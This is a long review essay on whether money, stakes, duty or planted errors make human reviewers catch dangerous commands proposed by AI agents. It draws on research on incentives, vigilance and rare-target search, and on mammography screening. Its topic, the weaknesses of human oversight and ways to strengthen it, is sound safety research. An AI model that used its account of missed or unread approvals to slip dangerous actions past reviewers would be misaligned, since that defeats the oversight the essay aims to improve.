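A review of laboratory experiments by Bonner and colleagues, published in 2000, compared the effect of pay across types of task. *Reducing cheap talk?* (Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf, 2025) reports that the review covered 131 experiments and concluded that pay was less likely to help with judgement and choice than with detection, memory or clerical work. Camerer and Hogarth describe a more detailed ranking from an earlier version of the review. Pay frequently helped in tasks that need little skill, such as spotting typing errors, assembling things or enduring pain. The evidence was weaker for memory, judgement and choice, and there was essentially no benefit in problem solving. Bonner and colleagues called skill "the most important, yet neglected moderator" of the effects of pay.

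Where reviewing an agent's actions falls in this ranking depends on how obvious the danger is. Noticing that a command deletes a folder named "customer-backups" is like spotting a typing error, at least while the reviewer stays attentive (long watches for rare events are a harder case). Working out that a harmless-looking change to a login script would let anyone in is problem solving. A study that varies stakes should report catch rates for obvious and subtle dangers separately, because an average would hide the difference.

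Not all of the evidence fits Bonner's ranking. Garbers and Konradt (2014), in *The effect of financial incentives on performance*, pooled 116 studies of individual pay and found an average benefit of 0.32 standard deviations. The benefit was smaller for less complex tasks (0.19), and larger for the quality of work (0.39) than for the quantity (0.28). An older pooled analysis by Jenkins and colleagues found a clear effect of pay on quantity and a weak one on quality, though only six of its 47 studies measured quality. The conflict with Bonner's ranking may be partly due to different meanings of "complex". A motivated person can improve at a complex workplace job in many ways, such as planning better or asking for help, but has few ways to do better on a difficult logic puzzle.

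Publication bias is a more serious problem, because the average of the published studies will be too high if journals prefer positive results or researchers pick the analysis that gives one. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies and corrected for this bias, which they say none of the earlier pooled analyses in psychology had done. The corrected effect was close to zero in field experiments. In the laboratory it was a partial correlation of 0.07 (plausible range 0.01 to 0.14), which means that pay accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in performance.

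That average covers schoolwork, blood donation, games and jobs, so it poorly predicts the effect on any particular task. Narrower analyses are more informative for reviewers. Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, pooled experiments in which 2,836 people answered questions like the bat-and-ball problem, with or without pay for correct answers. Pay improved scores by 0.21 standard deviations. Enke and colleagues found almost the same gain, 0.20, between their small and large bonuses. A much larger earlier analysis had found no effect of pay on this type of test, but Yechiam and Zeif found one when they reanalysed only its studies that paid in money.

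Pay has a similar-sized benefit for the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. On average across studies, about 45% of unpaid participants and 55% of paid ones avoid the mistake. If pay raised a reviewer's catch rate from 45% to 55% without adding false alarms, the reviewer's d' would rise by about 0.25. That would be useful, but probably smaller than the difference between a skilled reviewer and an average one. Pay hardly reduces other errors. Bröder and colleagues cite an experiment on six classic biases in which it raised accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points.

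Paying people for accuracy seems to improve their reasoning most reliably when the wrong answer is tempting. In these cases, they know enough to reject the answer and need only a reason to look again. Many approvals of dangerous commands could be mistakes of this kind, because "yes" is the easy response and a second look would often be enough to catch the problem.

When people lack a method, paying them for accuracy seems to achieve less than teaching them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) tested both in *Reducing the causal illusion*. Participants imagined that they were doctors and decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 30 patients. The drug was useless, since about 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. People in experiments like this often come to believe that the drug works, because they treat most of the patients, see most of them recover, and have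 few untreated patients to compare them with.

In the first experiment, 200 people rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and some were offered up to £2 for an accurate rating, on top of a £1 fee. The offer came just before the rating and made no noticeable difference, with the data favouring no effect by about six to one. In the second, the offer came before the first patient, so that participants had a reason to leave some patients untreated and compare, but it didn't help either. In the third, Vinas and colleagues briefly explained how to judge whether a drug works, including the idea of a comparison group, which the bonus had not prompted people to come up with. This reduced the error in the conditions where the error was strongest.

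### When pay makes people worse

In an experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe as striking, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen showed participants the grades of 20 students and asked them to predict which had won honours. Participants had a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and a warning that it was hard to beat, so their position resembled that of a person who works alongside an AI classifier. Those who were not paid for accuracy mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those paid 10 cents for each correct prediction relied more often on their own judgement and got 63%. The loss is small, and Camerer and Hogarth caution that many of the results in which pay does harm are open to dispute. Still, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw, so a conscientious reviewer with the power to overrule such a system could easily lower the catch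 rate by trying harder.

Payments that are too small can also do harm. In a laboratory study by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), people paid a small amount for solving IQ-test questions did worse than people paid nothing, while larger payments worked better than small ones. Psychologists and economists call this crowding out, because the money displaces the reasons people already had for doing the task well. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods* (2026), suggests that a low payment can signal that the task is unimportant, or turn a favour into badly paid work.

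In experiments, small payments probably don't usually crowd out people's own motivation. In Camerer and Hogarth's review, going from no pay to low pay helped more often than any other increase, and the Nairobi students did no worse with the small bonus than without it. Gneezy cites a replication from 2024. But experiments on this subject are often too small to measure a modest effect in either direction. Cala and colleagues cite a survey of 82 papers in which the typical study had only about 15 people in each condition. Crowding out would still be a real worry for a company that paid its engineers 20 cents for each dangerous command they caught, because engineers who had checked commands out of professional pride might conclude that the company didn't value checking very highly.

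At the other extreme, Ariely and colleagues offered people in rural India very large rewards in a study published in 2009. *Do Big Money Bonuses Really Increase Job Performance?* gives the three levels of pay as 4, 40 and 400 rupees, with the highest roughly equal to a month's salary. The tasks included packing metal pieces into a frame and playing an electronic memory game. Gneezy, who worked on the study, describes it as showing that very high rewards can lower performance in tasks that draw on memory, creativity or dexterity. The usual explanations are that people under pressure start to monitor actions they normally perform without thinking, or become too agitated to concentrate.

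Enke and colleagues paid about as much relative to local incomes and found no clear sign of choking. Scores on the two abstract problems were 3 and 5 percentage points lower with the large bonus than with the small one, but these gaps could easily be due to chance. The type of task may explain why the studies' results differ. Students had plenty of time to answer questions in writing, while a moment's lapse in a memory game can hurt a player's score. Ordinary review of an agent's commands is more like the written questions. Choking seems more likely when an agent is already doing damage and someone has a minute to work out how to stop it.

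Paying for accuracy can also make people overconfident. Bröder and colleagues asked people to study a list of 60 words and predict how likely they were to remember each one. Some of them could earn or lose up to 5 cents a word depending on how accurate the prediction was. In two experiments with 128 and 129 people, the payments raised predictions overall, well above what people went on to remember. The payments made people slightly better at telling which words they would remember and which they would forget in the first experiment, but not in the second. Bröder and colleagues also describe studies in which rewards for accurate confidence ratings made people more confident but no more accurate, while penalties for inaccurate ratings reduced overconfidence somewhat.

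Reviewers rely on their own confidence when they decide whether to look something up or ask a colleague. If a bonus makes them more confident but no better informed, they may check less. Penalties might work better than bonuses, but the evidence comes from memory and simple perception tasks in which participants didn't decide whether to ask for help.

### Must experiments pay?

Economists decided decades ago that experiments in their journals should pay participants for performance. Vernon Smith, a founder of experimental economics, argued in 1976 that people who only imagine making a profit have weak and erratic motives. Camerer and Hogarth searched the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997 and found that every experiment paid participants for performance. A standard textbook called failing to pay this way a "fatal error". Psychologists continued to use hypothetical questions and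 flat fees.

Hertwig and Ortmann made the best-known case for paying participants, as economists do, in 2001. Gneezy reports that they looked at 186 studies from a journal of decision research and found only ten that had compared paying people with not paying them. Five of the ten found no significant effect. Hertwig and Ortmann nevertheless concluded that payments often bring decisions closer to what theory prescribes and can make the data much less variable. Less variable data make a real difference between two groups easier to detect, which is a good reason to pay even when payment doesn't change the average. But Camerer and Hogarth had already pointed out that researchers might reduce variability more cheaply, for example with statistical methods that give less weight to extreme answers.

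Gneezy, an economist who has run several of the main experiments on pay, recommends paying participants as standard practice but now argues against making it an inflexible condition of publication, partly because payment schemes can confuse people. In one study Gneezy describes, experimenters used a popular scheme that rewards people for reporting their beliefs truthfully. Participants knew the correct probability, so the experimenters could check whether their reports were truthful. When the instructions explained the payments in detail, more than 40% of the reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants reported truthfully throughout. People were most truthful when they did not see the numbers behind the scheme.

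Large imaginary stakes may also imitate large real stakes better than small real stakes do. Gneezy and colleagues studied the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that contradicts the standard economic theory of decisions under risk. The pattern became stronger as the stakes rose. People's choices in imaginary gambles for large sums also predicted their choices in real gambles for large sums better than their choices in real gambles for small sums did. If the same held for AI oversight, asking a tester to imagine that a command would run on a hospital's servers might be more realistic than offering a dollar for the right answer.

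In another gambling study, however, real stakes did affect people's choices. Holt and Laury (2002) gave people a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and multiplied the prizes by up to 90. People became markedly more cautious as real prizes grew, but multiplying imaginary prizes had little effect. People also overstate what they would pay for things. In one experiment in Camerer and Hogarth's review, 31% of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but 9% bought it when the choice was real. A later analysis of 28 studies found a smaller gap, with stated values typically 1.35 times the real ones.

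Unlike the Nairobi tasks, the lottery and shopping experiments have no correct answer. Real money changes how much risk people accept and what they are willing to give up, even when it does little for their reasoning. This suggests that stakes might affect a reviewer's threshold more than d'. Approving a doubtful command is partly a gamble, and a person might take that gamble in a test environment but refuse it at work without being any better at recognising danger. The shift may be modest, though, since people tend to move their thresholds too little.

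Gneezy distinguishes between finding the direction of an effect and measuring its size. Hypothetical stakes may be good enough to find the direction, such as whether people approve more commands late in a session, but measuring the size requires real and sufficiently large stakes. The 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's study is a measure of size, so it is more likely to change with the stakes than the comparison between early and late prompts.

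### How reviewing differs from a laboratory problem

Reviewing an AI agent's actions has much in common with these laboratory tasks. There is often a correct answer that the reviewer could find from the available information, and a tempting wrong one. The reviewer usually decides alone and gets no help with reasoning about rare events. For reviewers who have read a command carefully but misunderstood it, Enke and colleagues' results suggest that higher stakes would mostly make them look longer without changing their decision.

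These results are a much worse guide to commands that nobody read. The Nairobi students spent more than two and a half minutes on each cognitive reflection question even without a bonus, so they were already doing most of the useful work. A developer with a queue of permission prompts may give each one a second or two, which leaves much more room for extra effort. Camerer and Hogarth similarly note that volunteers tend to be keen already, and they expect pay to help more in jobs that are boring or that people don't much care about. The closest laboratory evidence for skipped prompts therefore comes from proofreading and clerical work, where pay often does help.

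Most of the payments in these experiments rewarded correct answers, and participants lost nothing for wrong ones. At worst, a Nairobi student went home with only the attendance fee. By contrast, a reviewer at work gets little credit for an ordinary correct approval but may suffer badly for approving a disastrous action. Camerer and Hogarth note that university ethics committees strongly object to experiments in which participants lose money, so researchers know little about whether losses affect performance differently from gains.

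The students also couldn't take the evening to read about probability or ask someone who understood it, as a worried professional would with a hard problem. At work, stakes can lead people to learn more as well as use what they already know. An engineer responsible for a database has a reason to learn which commands can destroy it, long before an agent proposes one. Camerer and Hogarth think short experiments may therefore understate the effect of incentives. In several of the studies they reviewed, one earlier session of practice helped about as much as doubling or tripling the pay, and in some it helped far more.

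Practice teaches people only if they find out when they were wrong, and Camerer and Hogarth doubt that incentives would have much effect without such feedback. Reviewers may rarely get that feedback. An approved command that leaks a password looks like any other successful command until someone uses the password. A refused command never runs, so the reviewer may not learn whether it was dangerous.

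## Can rewards keep people alert when unsafe actions are rare?

Every question the Nairobi students answered contained a problem to solve, but a reviewer of a well-behaved agent may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears. This creates two difficulties. Attention tends to decline the longer a watch lasts (the vigilance decrement), and even rested people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

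In Anthropic's study, testers who met the dangerous command late in a session had worked longer and had also seen more harmless prompts. Either could have lowered the catch rate late in the session. Experiments with rewards suggest that money affects these two problems differently.

### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force noticed that its radar operators became less efficient over a shift, as *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* recounts. In 1948, Norman Mackworth studied the problem by asking people to watch a clock hand for two hours and respond whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. Their attention declined after half an hour. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still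 dispute its cause after more than 75 years.

According to resource theories, attention draws on a limited supply that only rest can restore, so a reward could not prevent the decline in alertness. In the opportunity-cost theory, people don't run out of attention but shift it to other things, such as planning their evening, once those seem more worthwhile than the task. A reward could then prevent the decline, as long as plenty remained to be gained or lost. In most paid experiments, though, the amount still at stake shrinks as the session goes on.

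In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) tested whether constant stakes would keep people alert. Participants watched photographs that faded into one another about every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a button for city scenes, which made up 90% of the photographs, and not press it for mountains. Everyone started with $18. In one version, each mistaken press for a mountain cost 25 cents. In the other, participants would lose all $18 if they pressed for one particular mountain, outlined in green. They believed it could appear at any time, but the experimenters always showed it after ten minutes and analysed only the period before it.

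The small losses improved performance but didn't stop it from declining over time. People told mountains from cities better than an unpaid group in the team's 2014 study had, but their discrimination (d') still fell by 0.07 to 0.08 a minute. In the 2014 study, the team found the same pattern with three other reward schemes, including one that let people finish sooner if they did well.

When $18 was at stake on a single photograph, d' did not reliably decline in four of the five runs. The exception was a group that did this version first, after only a minute or two of practice, but another group in the same position showed no reliable decline. Each group had only about 18 people, so it is unclear whether lack of practice caused the decline. Practice also partly explains the higher d' in large-loss runs. In one experiment, average d' rose from 2.87 in an unpaid run to 3.76 in the large-loss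 run that followed. When another group did the large-loss version twice, d' rose from 3.05 to 3.36, which suggests that practice could account for about a third of the improvement.

In the large-loss version, ordinary mountains carried no penalty, but people still held back from responding to them about as accurately near the end as at the start. Expecting one important photograph seems to have kept them alert for all the others. Developers reviewing commands on a live system are in a similar position, because nearly every approval is harmless but one could be disastrous. However, Esterman's participants knew that the important photograph would appear within a few minutes, and it had a green outline, whereas a developer may wait months for a dangerous command that isn't marked that way.

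There is some evidence that people can regain attention they have lost over a much longer session. Esterman and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance worsened over two hours, along with a pupil response that indicates alertness. Both recovered when the experimenters then offered an incentive, which is hard to explain if the participants had used up their attention.

Rewards don't always raise the level of performance, however. Trach (2025) counts two later studies as replications of Esterman's 2014 result, but Robison (2018) found that neither money nor the chance to leave early changed performance on a sustained-attention task. People who could earn an early release reported feeling more motivated and letting their minds wander less, but did no better. If a company judged a bonus scheme by how alert its reviewers said they felt, it could easily conclude that an ineffective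 scheme was working.

### Rare targets

In radar watches and clock tests, the signal soon disappears. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes these tasks from medical screening, in which an image stays in view until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen until the user answers it, so searching for rare targets, as in medical screening, is probably the better comparison for most reviews of agents. Someone who watches an agent's actions scroll past without having to approve them is closer to a radar operator.

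In the best-known experiment on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in artificial X-ray images of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

People miss rare targets more often partly because they need stronger evidence before reporting one. They also give up on each image sooner. Some misses are slips of the hand. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last response, many of the misses disappeared, because searchers had often seen the target but had already pressed the key for "nothing there". Someone who approves a command out of habit may not get that chance, even if they regret it immediately, because the command may have already run. Slips can't be the whole explanation, though. Hadjipanayi,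 Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, cite an experiment in which people still missed rare targets more often even though slips were very unlikely and they could not stop searching early.

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether each answer was right, but it also increased false alarms.

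Money can have a similar effect. In *Reward delays quitting in visual search*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2023) showed 33 people displays of six bars and asked whether all were tilted or one was vertical. The colour of the display indicated whether participants would earn about one US cent for answering correctly and faster than their own average in practice. The experimenters also told them how common the vertical bar would be in each block.

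| Displays with a vertical bar | Misses, no reward | Misses, reward | False alarms, no reward | False alarms, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.7% | 16.0% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 8.8% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 4.7% | 6.0% |

The one-cent reward reduced misses by nearly a third when the bar was rare. Showing the bar in half of the displays, with no reward, halved them. Averaged across the three levels, the reward lowered the threshold and raised d' slightly, from 3.39 to 3.59. The change in threshold explains a little over half of the improvement in catches. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, where half the displays contained the bar, the reward lowered the threshold without clearly changing d'.

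The lower threshold is surprising, because the payment was the same for finding the bar as for correctly reporting that it was absent. Kang and colleagues suggest that people think of finding the target as their real goal, so a reward makes them more reluctant to give up. When bars were rare, people searched displays without one for 1,002 milliseconds if a reward was available and 961 if not. If the same is true of reviewers, even a badly designed bonus might encourage them to look a little harder for unsafe actions.

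In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) made the payments unequal by paying more for finding a target, and charging more for missing one, as targets became rarer. They conclude that higher rewards can restore the detection of rare targets, and that people maximise their expected reward once the calculation allows for people not valuing money in proportion to its amount. This could still be consistent with the evidence that people move their thresholds too little. Someone who feels that a $10 loss is only five times as bad as a $1 loss could be maximising satisfaction and still move the threshold less than the dollar amounts justify. An employer who wanted a particular catch rate would then have to offer more unequal payments than the simple formula implies.

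In Navalpakkam's experiments, the images appeared for only a twentieth of a second, so people could not have caught more by searching for longer. The improvement probably came mainly from a lower threshold for reporting a target. The improvement was also less consistent than the conclusion suggests. Kang and colleagues report that money had no stable effect on detection in the first experiment. The effect appeared only in the second, when participants competed for the highest payoff. Competition may have motivated them in a way that the payments alone did not.

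Reviewers usually have to watch for several kinds of danger at once. Hadjipanayi and colleagues had people search for three possible targets, some rarer than others, and earn points towards a £25 lottery. When the rarest targets earned the most points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. Rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also cite two studies that contradict Navalpakkam's result. In a collecting task they cite, people had unlimited time and preferred the most valuable items however rare they were, so rewards may work better without a deadline.

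### Cancers hidden among ordinary mammograms

None of these experiments had anything important at stake. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists in a working hospital also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it into the normal work of a breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, so half the cases they saw showed cancer.

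Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the separate session. Their expertise and responsibility for patients had not removed the problem. With only 50 cancers, chance could have moved the clinical figure by about 12 percentage points either way, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The comparison changed the setting as well as the prevalence. In the clinic, cancer was rare and the radiologists thought each image belonged to a patient waiting for a result. In the separate session, cancer was common, no patient's care depended on the answer, and the radiologists may have had fewer interruptions. If real stakes made them more careful in the clinic, rarity must have raised misses by more than 18 percentage points. If working conditions in the clinic made them less accurate, rarity raised misses by less than that. To separate the causes,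 researchers would need to test rare cancers in a session without patients, or common cancers in a clinic.

Even so, the result suggests that real stakes may not be enough to keep people from missing rare dangers. Detection was worse in the clinic, where the stakes were much higher, though some of the additional misses may have been acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms.

### What it costs to pay for checking

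Economists offer a different explanation for misses, which is that people choose not to look because looking is rarely worth the effort. The more reliable an AI system is, the less reason people have to look. Bastani and Cachon, of the Wharton School, call the resulting problem the human-AI contracting paradox. As the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises it in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI systems as those systems become more reliable.

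Suppose that checking an item costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort, that the AI makes one error in 1,000 items, and that a check finds 80% of errors. A check then changes the result for only one item in 1,250. If the company pays for each correct output, the reviewer gains an extra payment from checking once in 1,250 items. The payment would have to be at least $1,250 to make checking worthwhile:

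$$\text{payment} \geq \frac{\text{cost of a check}}{p \times \text{share of errors that a check finds}} = \frac{\$1}{0.001 \times 0.8} = \$1{,}250$$

Here p is the AI's error rate. The company would have to pay this amount on almost every item, because at least 999 of every 1,000 outputs are correct whether or not anyone checks them. It would spend about $1.25 million per 1,000 items to prevent less than one error on average.

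Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the company can't observe effort. The reviewer knows the AI's error rate, p, and chooses how hard to work. Each additional bit of effort is harder and helps less than the one before, so the reviewer stops when more effort isn't worth the extra expected pay. Effort can increase accuracy only on items the AI got wrong, so the accuracy it adds is proportional to p. If pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, the payment rate must grow at least in proportion to 1/p to keep effort above any fixed level. A tenfold drop in the error rate therefore requires at least a tenfold increase in the payment rate.

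A more complicated rule could pay little for moderate accuracy and much more near perfection. Yin and colleagues show that this slows the growth in required pay but doesn't stop it. Near an accuracy of 1 − p, where p is the AI's error rate, pay has to rise with accuracy at a rate of at least some constant divided by p. Adding up these minimum rates from low to near-perfect accuracy gives a total proportional to the logarithm of 1/p. If the AI improves from one error in 100 items to one in 10,000, 1/p becomes 100 times larger, but its logarithm only doubles. For reviewers who value each extra dollar less than the last, the required pay rises faster than the logarithm.

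This proof assumes that a single pay rule must keep reviewers working at every possible error rate. A company that knows its AI's error rate could design a rule for that rate alone. In the example above, it could offer $2,220 for a batch of 1,000 items with no errors. A reviewer who checked nothing would win 37% of the time, and one who checked everything would win 82% of the time. Checking everything would therefore raise a reviewer's expected pay by about $1,000, enough to cover the effort of checking the batch. The company would pay an average of only $1.82 per item. As with Esterman's $18 photograph, one mistake would lose the whole prize, so a reviewer who checked every item would still go unpaid 18% of the time. Someone would also have to establish the right answer to all 1,000 items, and the batches would have to grow as errors became rarer.

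A bounty for each verified catch avoids the paradox more simply. It still has to be $1,250, because the reviewer has to check an average of 1,250 items to earn it. But the company pays it only once per 1,250 items on average, or $1 per item, which equals the cost of the effort. Yin's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only pay based on whether the final output is correct. From that output alone, the company can't tell whether the reviewer corrected an error or the AI made none.

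Before a bounty is paid, someone has to confirm that the AI was wrong, which might take a specialist an hour for a harmful command. If false reports carry no penalty, reviewers have a reason to report everything in the hope of a bounty. A reviewer who checks 50 items a day would earn one bounty every five weeks on average, which is a long time to stay motivated without feedback.

### Errors planted on purpose

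Yin and colleagues propose that the company replace the AI's output with a known wrong answer on a small, random share of items, and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If the company plants errors in 5% of items and a check catches 80% of them, each check has a 4% chance of earning the bonus. A $25 bonus then covers the $1 cost of a check on average, regardless of how often the AI itself makes errors.

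| Pay scheme | Payment if the AI errs once in 1,000 items | Average cost per item | Payment if the AI errs once in 10,000 items | Average cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For each correct output | $1,250 | about $1,250 | $12,500 | about $12,500 |
| For each verified catch | $1,250 | $1 | $12,500 | $1 |
| For each planted error caught | $25 | $1 | $25 | $1 |

These are the smallest payments that would get a selfish reviewer to check, and they exclude the cost of creating planted errors or verifying real ones. Making checks easier would reduce all of these payments. For example, if a better interface halved the effort of checking, the $25 bonus would fall to $12.50. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also recommends making inspection faster or easier.

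Another way to keep people checking is to use an AI that makes more mistakes. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes work by the economist Susan Athey in which a system that errs often enough to keep people making an effort can produce the best results. A company could instead use the more reliable system and plant errors for its reviewers to find.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect as well as the incentive problem. In the example, a reviewer would see an error in about one item in 20 instead of one in 1,000. If the reviewer has a d' of 2 and counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, the best threshold would then catch about 32% of errors instead of less than 1%, but the company would have to accept that about seven in every 1,000 correct items would be wrongly stopped.

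*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) comes close to testing this idea. In its experiments, people searched displays for a rare letter. The experimenters mixed in displays with known targets and told people afterwards whether they had answered correctly. People missed fewer of the rare targets. But when there were two kinds of rare target, the benefit for each depended on how often the experimenters had planted that kind. A company that planted only file deletions might therefore train its reviewers to notice deletions but do little to help them spot a leaked password.

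Planted cases may also be no more effective than a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study, found that adding planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Double screening is a demanding comparison, so planted cases may still help, but a company could reasonably spend the money on a second reviewer instead.

The payment scheme works only if reviewers cannot recognise planted errors without doing the check. Suppose they can recognise half of them at a glance. About 2.6% of the remaining items are then planted errors, so the bonus has to rise from $25 to about $49 to make a check worthwhile. The company also pays $49 for each planted error that reviewers recognise at a glance, which raises its average spending from $1 to about $2.20 per item. If reviewers can recognise all of the planted errors, they can collect every bonus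 without checking any genuine outputs.

Yin and colleagues suggest reusing errors that the AI made and people later corrected. These are hard to recognise as planted because they are genuine. But the pool contains only errors that someone noticed, so the subtlest and most dangerous ones may be missing. Altering correct outputs instead provides as many errors as the company wants but may leave signs of tampering. Those signs matter less in tasks where most of the effort goes into finding mistakes. A proofreader who has to read the whole text to find a planted error will be reading for real ones too.

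Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data, where it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 70 to 80%. The reviewers were simulated and chose their effort as the model predicts. The savings depend on real reviewers doing the same, and the experiments did not test that.

### Duty and fear of blame

The selfish reviewer in these calculations also knows exactly how often the AI errs, but real reviewers have to guess from experience. If the AI errs once in 1,000 items, about 61% of reviewers will get no errors in their first 500. Many of them may conclude that checking is pointless, and they won't discover their mistake if they stop checking. Other people overestimate rare dangers, especially after a well-publicised disaster, and would check more than these calculations predict.

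Fear of blame works like a fine. Yin's model leaves out fines because its payments can't fall below zero. If a reviewer had to pay $1,250 for each error that got through, a flat fee of $1.25 per item would cover both the effort of checking and the expected fines. Hardly anyone would accept such a contract, but an employee who might lose a job over a deleted database already faces something similar. In the example, a loss that felt as bad as $1,250 would be enough to motivate a check, and a developer working on a live system could easily face a loss that bad.

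Like pay, blame motivates reviewers less as the AI improves. If errors fell to one in a million items, the feared loss would have to be worth $1.25 million. The loss would also have to be larger if reviewers expected to escape responsibility. When only one missed error in ten is likely to be traced to the person who approved it, an error rate of one in 1,000 requires a feared loss of $12,500.

Professional duty can be more durable, depending on what a person feels obliged to do. An engineer who would feel guilty only if something went wrong is in the same position as one who fears a fine. But an engineer who would be ashamed to approve a command unread has a reason to check every time, however reliable the AI is. That shame has to be worth only $1 per item, and it doesn't need to grow as errors become rarer. The contracting paradox therefore applies much less to people who care about doing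 the check itself, although even they may find it too much effort if there are too many prompts.

Duty can ensure that people look, but they can still miss things. The radiologists presumably did look at the mammograms in which they missed cancer. In the economic model, the share of errors that a check finds depends only on effort, but Wolfe's luggage experiment suggests that it also falls when errors are rare. People found 93% of the targets when they were common and 70% when they were rare. If a check that normally finds 80% of errors found only 60% when errors were rare, the payment for each correct output would have to rise from $1,250 to about $1,670. Even a conscientious reviewer who checked everything would miss 40% of errors instead of 20%. More motivation of the right kind may recover some of that loss. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports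 a benefit from people's own interest in the task, but its other remedy, giving people false feedback about their performance, would be hard to justify in a workplace.

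## Do people detect danger differently at work than in a study?

The clearest evidence about stakes would come from giving the same people the same task twice, with real consequences only once, and changing nothing else. Nobody has done this with reviewers of AI agents. Researchers in other fields have come fairly close, but something besides the stakes changed in every case. They have asked radiologists to reread mammograms from their own clinics, had bank customers log in to either their own account or an invented one, and compared baseball umpires' calls at decisive and unimportant moments of the same game.

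### Mammograms with and without a patient

A radiologist who reads screening mammograms decides which women to recall for further tests. In a clinic, a missed cancer can grow and a false alarm can frighten a healthy woman. Neither can happen when the radiologist reads old images for a study.

In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory. Each radiologist had already read some of them in the clinic, and the rest were new to all nine. Cancer was more common among these mammograms than in a clinic. The radiologists' original decisions in the clinic were better on average than their decisions in the laboratory (p = 0.035) and varied less from one radiologist to another (p < 0.01).

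We would expect this if real patients made doctors more careful, and the narrower spread resembles the effect of pay in Camerer and Hogarth's review. But the radiologists also had more help in the clinic. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) note in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists had computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas, only in the clinic. In another study with a higher catch rate in the clinic, doctors there could also consult ultrasound and magnified images that the test left out. Such extra evidence improves discrimination regardless of how much the doctor cares.

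The higher prevalence of cancer in the laboratory should have helped radiologists perform better there. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a separate session where half the cases were cancers than they did in the clinic, which is the opposite of Gur's result. In Gur's study, either the software or the presence of patients may have outweighed the effect of prevalence, but the design can't separate the two.

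Soh and colleagues tried to give their readers the same information in both settings. Ten expert readers from an Australian screening programme each reread 200 examinations they had reported one to five years earlier. Five did this twice, once in their usual clinic and once in a laboratory, with the women's earlier mammograms available for comparison. The other five worked in the laboratory without the earlier images. Median catch rates were higher in all the tests than in the original reports, and false alarms changed little. The increases in catch rate were not statistically significant, but a combined measure of accuracy rose significantly in four of the 15 individual comparisons and fell significantly in none.

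These readers seem to have done better when nothing was at stake, but the choice of cases could explain much of the improvement. Half of the sets contained ten cancers that the reader had caught at work and ten that the same reader had missed, so the clinic catch rate for those sets was 50% by design. The other sets had fewer misses because not enough were available. If a reader had a 70% chance of catching each of these cancers on any given day, they would catch about 14 of the 20 on rereading, and their catch rate would rise from 50% to 70% with no change in skill or effort.

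As a check, Soh and colleagues had five other readers go through one of the sets twice. The readers' median catch rate was 70% both times, so rereading alone made no difference. The problem remains, because Soh and colleagues had picked the cases before either reading.

The individual decisions are more informative. When readers had the earlier images, their test decisions agreed with their clinical decisions at 0.72 or 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and unrelated ratings would score about 0.5. For readers who took the same test twice, agreement between their two sets of decisions was 0.77. The test sets contained many past mistakes, which probably lowered the agreement with clinical decisions, so real patients may have changed these experts' decisions very little.

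A larger comparison also found little difference in catch rates. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, gave 83 American radiologists test sets of about 110 mammograms. Catch rates ranged from 72% to 83% across the test sets and from 73% to 83% when clinics first read the same images. False alarm rates were 31% to 38% in the tests and 38% to 53% in the clinics. However, radiologists outside the study had done 80% of the clinical readings. Participants also viewed digitised films on personal computers, which may have hidden some detail.

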